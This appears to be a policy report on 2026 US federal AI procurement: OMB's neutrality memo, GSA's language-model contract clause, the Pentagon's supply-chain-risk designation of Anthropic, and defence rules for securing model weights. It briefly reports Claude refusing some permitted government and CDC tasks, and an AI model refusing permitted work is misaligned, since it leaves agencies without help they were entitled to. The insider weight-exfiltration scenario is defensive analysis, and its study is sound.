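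M-26-04 has features that a requirement for frontier safety testing would need. Agencies must ask for information about a model's development whenever they buy a language model, including as part of another product, and can make payment depend on the answers. The neutrality requirement also partly covers the development process, because it concerns what developers intentionally build into their models. The administration has therefore accepted that the government may set conditions on how developers train the models it buys. A future OMB director could keep the whole procedure and replace the tests for bias with tests of whether a model gives serious help with weapons.

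Agencies could begin under the present text, because Vought allows them in a footnote to use the disclosures more broadly in evaluating offers if the solicitation includes suitable criteria. An agency could therefore favor a bidder whose system card reports rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

However, the memorandum currently gives agencies little reason to ask about severe risk. It says the enhanced requests should focus on actions "directly relevant to the Principles", but a model can be accurate and politically neutral and still help someone attack a power grid. The basic requests are for documents that frontier developers mostly already have. A developer could also make many neutrality changes in the system prompt of its government version, at little cost and without changing the model other customers use.

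M-26-04 also has weaknesses in how it enforces its principles. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too little. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them. The political wording may not last, since GSA mostly removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its own clause after commenters objected, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

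Some of the enhanced requests could also discourage safety measures. An agency may ask which outputs a developer's filters block and what the developer changed to comply with other governments' rules, which would include safety laws in California or the European Union. Officials could use the answers to confirm that safeguards exist. But a developer that expected officials to treat refusals or compliance with those rules as signs of ideology might want fewer safeguards to report. No public evidence shows that this has happened under M-26-04.

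For now, M-26-04 is better understood as a demand about political content and accuracy than as a safety requirement. OMB already has a procedure for obtaining information from developers, so the obstacle to a safety requirement is OMB's choice of what to ask. Vought issued M-26-04 only six weeks before he rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach to software security, so OMB was willing to impose uniform terms on every agency when it cared enough about the subject. It has left tests of frontier models' cyber capabilities to a separate process under Executive Order 14409 that is voluntary for developers.

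## GSA's contract clause for language models

OMB tells agencies what to ask AI suppliers but leaves most of the contract wording to the agencies. GSA spent much of 2026 drafting its own clause, 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation, which can apply to language models that agencies across the government buy through GSA contracts. It published drafts in March and June. A third version, published on 28 September, took effect on 19 October.

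At a public session in July, GSA officials said they wanted to protect the public's data while helping agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Most of the clause covers government data, including who owns it, where the supplier may store it and whether the supplier may train on it. But a few terms affect how a developer runs its safeguards, and GSA changed those terms considerably between March and September.

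### The three texts compared

The March column below is based on the draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The other two columns are based on accounts by lawyers and the trade press, chiefly Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), and FedScoop.

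| Provision | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which the language model is a "material feature" and directly receives or produces government data |
| Permitted government uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Narrower licence | Licence to use the model, with no report that the March wording returned |
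| Refusals under the supplier's own policies | Banned | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and nonpartisan | Duty to ensure neutrality, and a ban on adding partisan bias through training or configuration | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for models from companies incorporated in the US | Preference for US systems, with exceptions for fully open models and open components |
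| Flow-down | Contractor answers for its AI providers | Companion clauses for four kinds of supplier | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Incident notice | 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours, for incidents affecting any company that handles government data | 72 hours, for incidents affecting the contracted model that may affect government data |
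| Government testing | At any time. Agency may suspend use until the supplier fixes a problem | Same power to suspend | Automated assessments. Agency may suspend use at any time |

### The March licence and the ban on refusals

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause overrode any of the supplier's commercial terms that conflicted with it.

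GSA also wrote that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, which limited the ban's effect. For example, a federal scientist might ask a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily. The developer may forbid such questions in its usage policy, block them with a separate filter, and train the model to decline them. Under the March draft, the clause would have overridden the usage policy. The developer would probably have had to turn off the filter too, since it could do so without changing the weights. But the model could have kept any refusals it learned in training.

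A refusal required by law is not discretionary. But most safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, so GSA could have treated many of the filters developers adopt under them as discretionary.

A ban like this is reasonable in some respects. Agencies, unlike suppliers, answer to Congress and the courts for how they use a tool. Some officials also need answers to dangerous questions, for instance to prepare for a biological attack, and a supplier could interrupt their work by changing its policy. The main problem is that a filter cannot tell whether a purpose is lawful. Although the licence covered only lawful purposes, removing the filter would also have helped a malicious employee or an intruder with a stolen password. An agency could reduce this risk by limiting unfiltered access to a few vetted staff, but the draft did not require this.

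The March draft also let an agency and a contractor jointly revise the paragraph containing the ban for a particular order. A large developer would have had a better chance of winning such a change than a small reseller. Even if the ban had stayed in an order, it would have had little effect on other customers, because a developer could have switched off the filter in a government version only.

Another March provision could have weakened safeguards, though less directly. It required "eyes off" handling, under which the supplier's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Some developers have staff review suspicious conversations for signs of misuse, and they would have had to argue that these reviews were strictly necessary for one of those purposes.

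Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) discussed the draft alongside the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which the department demanded to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Pullin and colleagues report that GSA removed both the broad licence and the ban on refusals from the June draft. Under the September text, an agency that dislikes a model's refusals can still stop using the model, but the clause gives it no obvious basis for calling a refusal a breach of contract.

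### What industry asked for

GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment on the March draft, which it planned to add to its Multiple Award Schedule in the next update. On 19 March it extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from that update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The same alert noted that the draft did not refer to vendors' standard commercial terms, although the government generally tries to buy commercial products on terms close to those private customers get.

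Contractors made a similar complaint about the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the draft's breadth and departure from commercial practice. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased start and clearer ownership terms. It also called some of the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

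The companies disagreed about who should have the obligations. BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models. It said companies providing services based on those models "will unlikely be able to comply", and wanted them covered only if they built and ran custom systems for the government. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

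GSA mostly took the approach that Andrews recommended. The June draft had assigned duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies that were not party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). In September GSA required contractors to pass the clause's requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for protecting data but fits frontier safety poorly, because the developer decides which tests to run and which safeguards to build whether or not government data reaches its servers.

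### A policy in effect before formal rulemaking

GSA adopted the September text as a class deviation, which is an instruction to use different wording from the published regulation across a whole class of contracts. The text is not yet a final rule, despite the title of Mondaq's article. Koses (2026) tells contracting staff in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that they must follow such wording until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulation.

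GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), sought comments before any "deviation and/or formal rulemaking", leaving both routes open. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Formal rulemaking will bring another round of comments, but GSA has not given dates. In the meantime it can withdraw the clause with a memorandum, so developers have less reason to make expensive company-wide changes because of it.

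The clause applies to new GSA solicitations issued on or after 19 October. Contracting officers may add it to an existing contract, but under GSA's rules they must give the supplier "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined the Multiple Award Schedule before that date, in August 2025, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported. GSA intends to change Schedule contracts through mass modifications. In mid-November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described this as planned, under an update called Refresh 34, so the clause had probably not yet reached many of the contracts agencies use to buy the best-known chatbots.

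### Notice of weakened guardrails

Under the September text, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any "material change that materially increases" a model's bias, reduces its "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes it less accurate. This requirement is the closest the clause comes to a process commitment, because it concerns a developer's decisions about its own safeguards.

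Suppose a developer finds that its filter for questions about pathogens keeps blocking public health officials, and loosens it on 1 December. If the contractor learns of the change that day, and the reporting period starts then, as the March draft provided, the contractor has until 8 December to report it. By then the agency may have been using the looser version for a week. The Energy Department's clause is stricter on timing because it requires advance notice.

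The March draft required a notice to include the purpose of the change, its new risks or trade-offs, and how the supplier had evaluated it. An agency could have learned from such a notice whether anyone had tested the looser filter before release.

The contractor initially judges whether a change is material, so it has some leeway not to report small ones. Several small changes could add up to a large one without any of them seeming worth reporting. The reporting duty also doesn't require a minimum level of protection, so a developer with few safeguards has little to report. The duty probably doesn't cover changes to a developer's published safety framework. A company could then double the level of risk at which it promises to delay a release without having to notify the government, provided that the government's model stayed the same.

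### Government safety assessments

The government may also run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". GSA's March draft required contractors to provide the tools for these tests and allowed the government to keep its questions secret. Secrecy is valuable because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

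GSA could use the guardrail notices to decide when to repeat the assessments, and so measure how much protection a model has lost. Suppose GSA puts 500 dangerous questions to a model and it answers 10 of them. The developer then gives notice that it has loosened a filter, GSA repeats the test, and the model answers 40. GSA could then suspend the model.

This would still differ from frontier safety testing. GSA would be testing a finished service with its safeguards on, so a low score could mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge or that a filter blocked it. Automated questions are also a poor way to test whether an AI agent would break out of a test environment. The clause gives the government the right to test for safety but doesn't require any agency to do so.

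### Incidents, vetting and foreign governments

Contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery and then send daily updates. GSA narrowed this duty in September. The June draft covered any incident affecting a company that handled government data, so a contractor might have had to report the theft of an unreleased model from such a developer's research computers. The duty now covers only incidents that affect the model used in the contract and could affect government data, which would probably exclude this theft. The change spares contractors many irrelevant reports, but the government loses a way to learn about some serious security failures.

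A separate 72-hour deadline applies when a contractor learns that it has materially violated the clause. This deadline could apply, for example, to a contractor that realises it failed to report a weakened safeguard.

Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors' ability to handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says that contractors can rely on attestations, audit reports and FedRAMP materials. A contractor could therefore satisfy this duty with a SOC 2 report, without asking how the developer tested its model for severe risks.

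Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. The March version would have required disclosure of changes made for any "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework", which could be read to include state laws and private standards. According to MeriTalk's account of the September text, contractors no longer have to disclose a filter that a developer added to comply with California law, but they must disclose one added to comply with European Union law. The clause does not penalise such changes, but like OMB's similar request, it does not distinguish safety measures from censorship.

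### A small firm selling another company's model

Suppose a firm with 20 employees sells an agency a $400,000 tool that summarises inspection reports. The firm pays $3,000 a month to send the reports to a large developer's API. The clause applies because the agency is buying the summaries and the reports go straight to the model. If the firm sold a filing system with a minor "summarise" button, the clause would probably drop out of the contract automatically, unless the contracting officer specified otherwise.

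| Duty | Model's developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the reports, keep them out of training and delete them at the end | Yes, by flow-down, if its API agreement counts as a subcontract | Yes, and it must document the deletion |
| Vet how subcontractors handle data | Supplies evidence, such as an audit report | Yes |
| Report weakened guardrails | Tells the firm, if their agreement requires it | Tells the agency within seven days |
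| Report a replacement model | Tells the firm, if their agreement requires it | Tells the agency 30 days in advance |
| Report that the developer is retiring a model | Announces the date | Tells the agency within five business days and uses best efforts to offer the successor |
| Report security incidents | Tells the firm, if their agreement requires it | Tells the agency within 72 hours |
| Disclose changes made for foreign governments | Answers the firm's questions, if it is willing | Tells the agency after due diligence |
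| Pay to remove the tool after termination for cause | No direct duty | Up to 25% of the order, or $100,000 |

The firm must report several events that only the developer can see. If the developer loosens a filter without telling the firm, the firm may not find out until a customer notices, so it needs a term in its API agreement requiring the developer to disclose such events. Legal 500 advises contractors to update their supplier agreements for this reason.

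The developer has little financial reason to agree. The firm pays it $36,000 a year, or $14,400 in profit at a 40% margin, and negotiating special terms could cost more than that. But if 500 similar firms needed the same term, they would represent $7.2 million a year in profit, and the developer might write one standard addendum for everyone who resells its model to the government. Since it would already be writing the notices, it could offer them to its other business customers at almost no extra cost, even though no federal buyer required it to.

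If the firm instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers, the developer never receives the inspection reports, so the data duties fall on the firm and its hosting company. The developer may not even know that the agency is using its model. The firm would also control many of the safeguards and would itself have to report any weakening of them. GSA excused contractors from passing on its foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, code and data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models released only as weights, even though their developers may have no contract with the firm.

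### The remaining elements of a safety framework

The clause does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or to specify in advance which results would stop a release. It gives the government the power to stop using a model, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

The clause also has almost no protections for model weights. When the contract ends, a contractor must delete any weights it fine-tuned for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. The clause imposes no equivalent duty for the developer's base model, which is far more valuable to a thief. GSA also excluded most AI systems that contractors use internally. That exclusion was meant for ordinary office tools, but it leaves out a developer's use of an unreleased model in its own research.

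GSA could fill part of this gap during formal rulemaking by extending the seven-day notice requirement to changes in a developer's published safety framework. Requiring a signed certification of safety testing would be harder, because GSA's regulation allows new certifications only where a federal statute permits them. Extending the notice requirement would add little work for a developer that already announces such changes. But if GSA kept its present flow-down rules, the requirement would still not apply to a developer whose model runs entirely on other companies' servers.

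## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

GSA proposed its ban on refusals in March 2026 and dropped it by June. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made a similar demand of Anthropic and persisted with it. It wanted the company to give up two use restrictions, contract terms that limit what a customer may do with a model. When Anthropic refused, the government stopped buying from the company and tried to stop many other organisations from buying from it.

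### The demand and the refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a relationship that went well at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

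In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by telling staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

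Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have met this concern. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

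Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

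### Declining to buy and barring others

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". GSA, which had agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches of government, suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its AI platform for agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and others soon began removing Claude.

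Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

The government had taken four different steps, and the courts have since treated them differently.

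| Step | Who had to stop using or selling Claude | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The department stops buying Claude | The department | Allowed |
| Supply-chain-risk designations | Contractors, in their work for the department | In force under one statute, struck down under another |
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any company that does business with the military, even in unrelated work | Blocked |

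For example, an aircraft manufacturer might use Claude to write maintenance manuals for an Air Force jet and to answer emails from airlines. If the department had only stopped buying Claude, the manufacturer could have kept using it for both. The designation bars the manufacturer from using Claude for the manuals. Under Hegseth's announcement, it would also have had to stop using Claude for the emails.

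The wider steps made refusing much more expensive. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. At the 40% margin used in the earlier hypothetical examples, losing it would cost Anthropic up to $40 million a year in profit. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". At the same margin, losing $2 billion in revenue would cost it $800 million in profit, 20 times the maximum annual loss from the agreement alone.

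The figure of billions is Anthropic's own estimate of the effect if all the measures stood, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) says the company claims to have already lost billions of dollars in business. According to the California order, more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Judge Rita Lin gave this little weight because she had temporarily blocked the measures by then.

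### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a different court. Both statutes let the department exclude a supply chain risk, but they define the term differently.

10 U.S.C. 3252 defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713), the risk may come from "any person", and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate", as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. A company that openly trains its model to refuse some requests is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but it is easier to say that the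 company has manipulated the model, if "manipulate" simply means controlling how something works.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic under section 3252 on 27 August. She held that Congress had written the statute for covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier's public insistence on contract terms was neither. The department's reasons came from a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government stopped defending the warning and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

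Lin also found that Hegseth had not explained, as the statute requires, why milder measures would not work. She held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand, and the First Amendment by retaliating against its public criticism. The government's conduct made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity.

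Lin's August ruling did not require the department to keep buying Claude. MeriTalk reported that the department remained free to choose another vendor, and Lin (2026) had already written in her March injunction that it could switch to other AI providers if it did so lawfully.

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

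The majority accepted that Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, says the judges upheld the designation because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. They accepted that urgency excused the lack of notice, because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

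Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that she disagreed with the majority over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Whitford's (2026) *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

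The rulings differ largely because the statutes are worded differently, but the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin concluded that he was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. The timing can support either view. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract terms. But Amodei had by then published an essay and given an interview on the subject, and Michael's memorandum complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had also accepted the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk.

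On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflicting California ruling. Contractors whose agreements include terms based on the Act may meanwhile have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to.

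### A dependable tool and a supplier's terms

The department has a good reason to want tools without a supplier's conditions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer whose base is under drone attack can't wait for a company's approval. Elected leaders, unlike Amodei, also answer to voters for how the country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

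This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for the designation. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. If the department had broken them, Anthropic could have complained or gone to court, but Claude would have kept running.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model are a more serious concern, because they could occur in the middle of an operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause missions to fail. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is a black box, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's is no riskier than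 the others. The department already tests models on realistic tasks before relying on them, which can reduce the risk.

A supplier often knows better than its customer where a product is likely to fail. Amodei said that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Suppliers in other industries also set limits on what they will do. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. The case for overriding a supplier's terms would be stronger if the military had no other suppliers, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

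### The agreements with eight other companies

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not with Anthropic. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to deploy their AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use".

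That phrase resembles the term Anthropic refused, but it doesn't show that each company gave up the same protections. Some of the eight mainly sell chips or computing services and may never have restricted military uses. Others may have kept limits elsewhere in their contracts or in their models. OpenAI announced a deal with the department in February, hours after the break with Anthropic, and the two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was writing about a rival. If the safety layer has any effect, a developer can accept all lawful uses and still keep some technical safeguards.

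It is also unclear how much the designation influenced these companies. Hegseth had already said that other vendors did not share Anthropic's concerns, so they might have signed the same agreements if he had only dropped Anthropic as a vendor. The threat of designation probably matters more to a developer that objects to a term. Before February 2026, such a developer would have expected to lose a contract by refusing. Now it also has to consider the risk to its sales to every contractor that uses its model in Pentagon work. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

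### Use restrictions and safety frameworks

The dispute did not involve any of the five elements of a safety framework. The department did not demand that Anthropic stop testing for dangerous capabilities, raise the thresholds at which it would delay a release, or weaken the protection of its model weights. A developer could allow every lawful military use and still maintain all these safeguards, or forbid autonomous weapons and never test its models. The case is therefore poor evidence that military buyers object to safety frameworks, or that developers lose contracts by having them.

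But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect the safeguards that developers adopt under those frameworks. If tests show that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer may train it to refuse such requests. Such training also builds a restriction into the model, so it could count as manipulation under the majority's reading. If the model then refused to help military scientists prepare for a biological attack, the defense secretary could try to designate the developer a supply chain risk. He would also have to find that excluding the developer was necessary and that no milder measure would work.

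A milder measure will often be available. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

Claude Gov is itself a separate product with looser safeguards. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the monitoring system only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot affect what the model does. Anthropic could also have dropped its two restrictions for the military and kept them for other customers. If a buyer demanded that a developer cancel tests for dangerous capabilities, the effects would be harder to confine to that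 buyer, because customers usually share a model.

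## Defence contracts and the protection of model weights

A thief who copies the weights from a developer's research computers may get the same model that the Defense Department runs on its classified networks, even if the department guards its own copy well. SOC 2 and FedRAMP concentrate on the systems that serve customers. In December 2025 Congress told the department to write security rules that also cover the systems where developers build their models. In September 2026 two senators proposed requiring large AI contractors to certify reports on their security every 90 days, but neither measure binds developers yet.

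### An insider copies the weights

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer can read the weights of two models. The developer sells one to the Defense Department and has not yet released the other, which is more capable. Both are stored on a research cluster, a group of linked computers for training and testing models. A foreign company offers the engineer money, and the engineer sends both sets of weights to an outside server.

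If a model has a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, its weights take up two terabytes. An engineer could send them out of the cluster in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, and security staff would have much longer to notice it.

Senator Jim Banks warned of this kind of theft in an October 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth and OMB director Vought. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he cited the conviction that January of a former Google engineer who stole confidential information about its AI technology to benefit businesses in China. Banks accepted that leading AI companies have their own security programmes but argued that the companies could not handle the threat alone. In April, the Office of Senator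 Jim Banks (2026) had published a letter asking AI companies whether they could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers.

### RAND's security levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences would probably stop.

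| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber forces |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL3 is meant to stop an engineer acting alone. If a foreign intelligence service recruited the engineer and supplied technical help, the developer might need SL4 or SL5. RAND's recommendations include keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access to them, and letting researchers use a model through an interface that makes copying it difficult. With these measures, the engineer might have been able to experiment on both models without access to the weight files.

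SOC 2 and FedRAMP do not correspond neatly to these levels, because their assessors work from a list of criteria or controls, while RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker it should withstand. A developer at SL3 could probably pass a SOC 2 audit of its research cluster, but passing would not show that a developer had reached SL3. Under either programme, an assessor might never look at the computers the engineer used.

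### What self-attestation failed to achieve

The Defense Department already has a programme for checking its suppliers' own computers, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which grew out of a failure of self-attestation. From the end of 2017, the department expected contractors that held controlled unclassified information (sensitive government data that is not secret, such as drawings of an aircraft part) to meet 110 NIST security requirements. Contractors mostly judged their own compliance, and when the department's inspector general audited a group of them in 2019, it found that they did not consistently follow the rules.

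One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was really minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. The company did not correct its score for almost a year, by which time the Defense Department had held a score 246 points too high for more than two years. In 2025 MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act.

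CMMC has three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The contractor assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses the 110 NIST requirements. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an accredited private assessor checks compliance every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements to resist more capable attackers, and government assessors check them.

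A senior official at the company must also affirm compliance every year. The department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company a little over $100,000, not counting the cost of the controls themselves. That is a serious expense for a machine shop, though trivial for a frontier developer. Friedman (2025) reported in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* that a Senate draft of the 2026 defence act called for a study of how small businesses were complying with CMMC.

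Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) traces the programme to the defence act for fiscal 2020 and notes that the department finalised it only in autumn 2025, when many contractors were still unprepared. The department had announced a five-level version in 2020 and cut it to three levels the following year. Under its 2025 schedule, third-party Level 2 assessments were to become a general condition of the relevant contracts only from November 2026.

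CMMC would probably not have stopped the engineer. Its Level 2 requirements include limiting access, keeping logs and training staff to recognise insider threats, but they apply to systems that hold or protect the government's information. Many contractors keep that information in a separate "enclave" so that assessors need to examine less of the company. An AI developer could do the same and leave its research cluster outside, because the weights of a commercial model are normally the developer's own property, not government data.

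### Section 1513 follows the model

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. Its definition of covered technology also includes "all associated components" of such a system's development and deployment, listing source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system, training data, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

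This definition would solve the enclave problem. If the department buys a model, the copy of its weights on the research cluster would also be covered, even if that cluster has never held government data. The original weights would probably still be covered if the developer argued that extra training made the government version a separate model, because they would be a component in that version's development.

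The framework must address risks including poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, tampering, and the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Section 1513 mentions insider threats only in connection with the department's own workforce, so a rule covering an engineer at the developer would have to rest on the language about theft.

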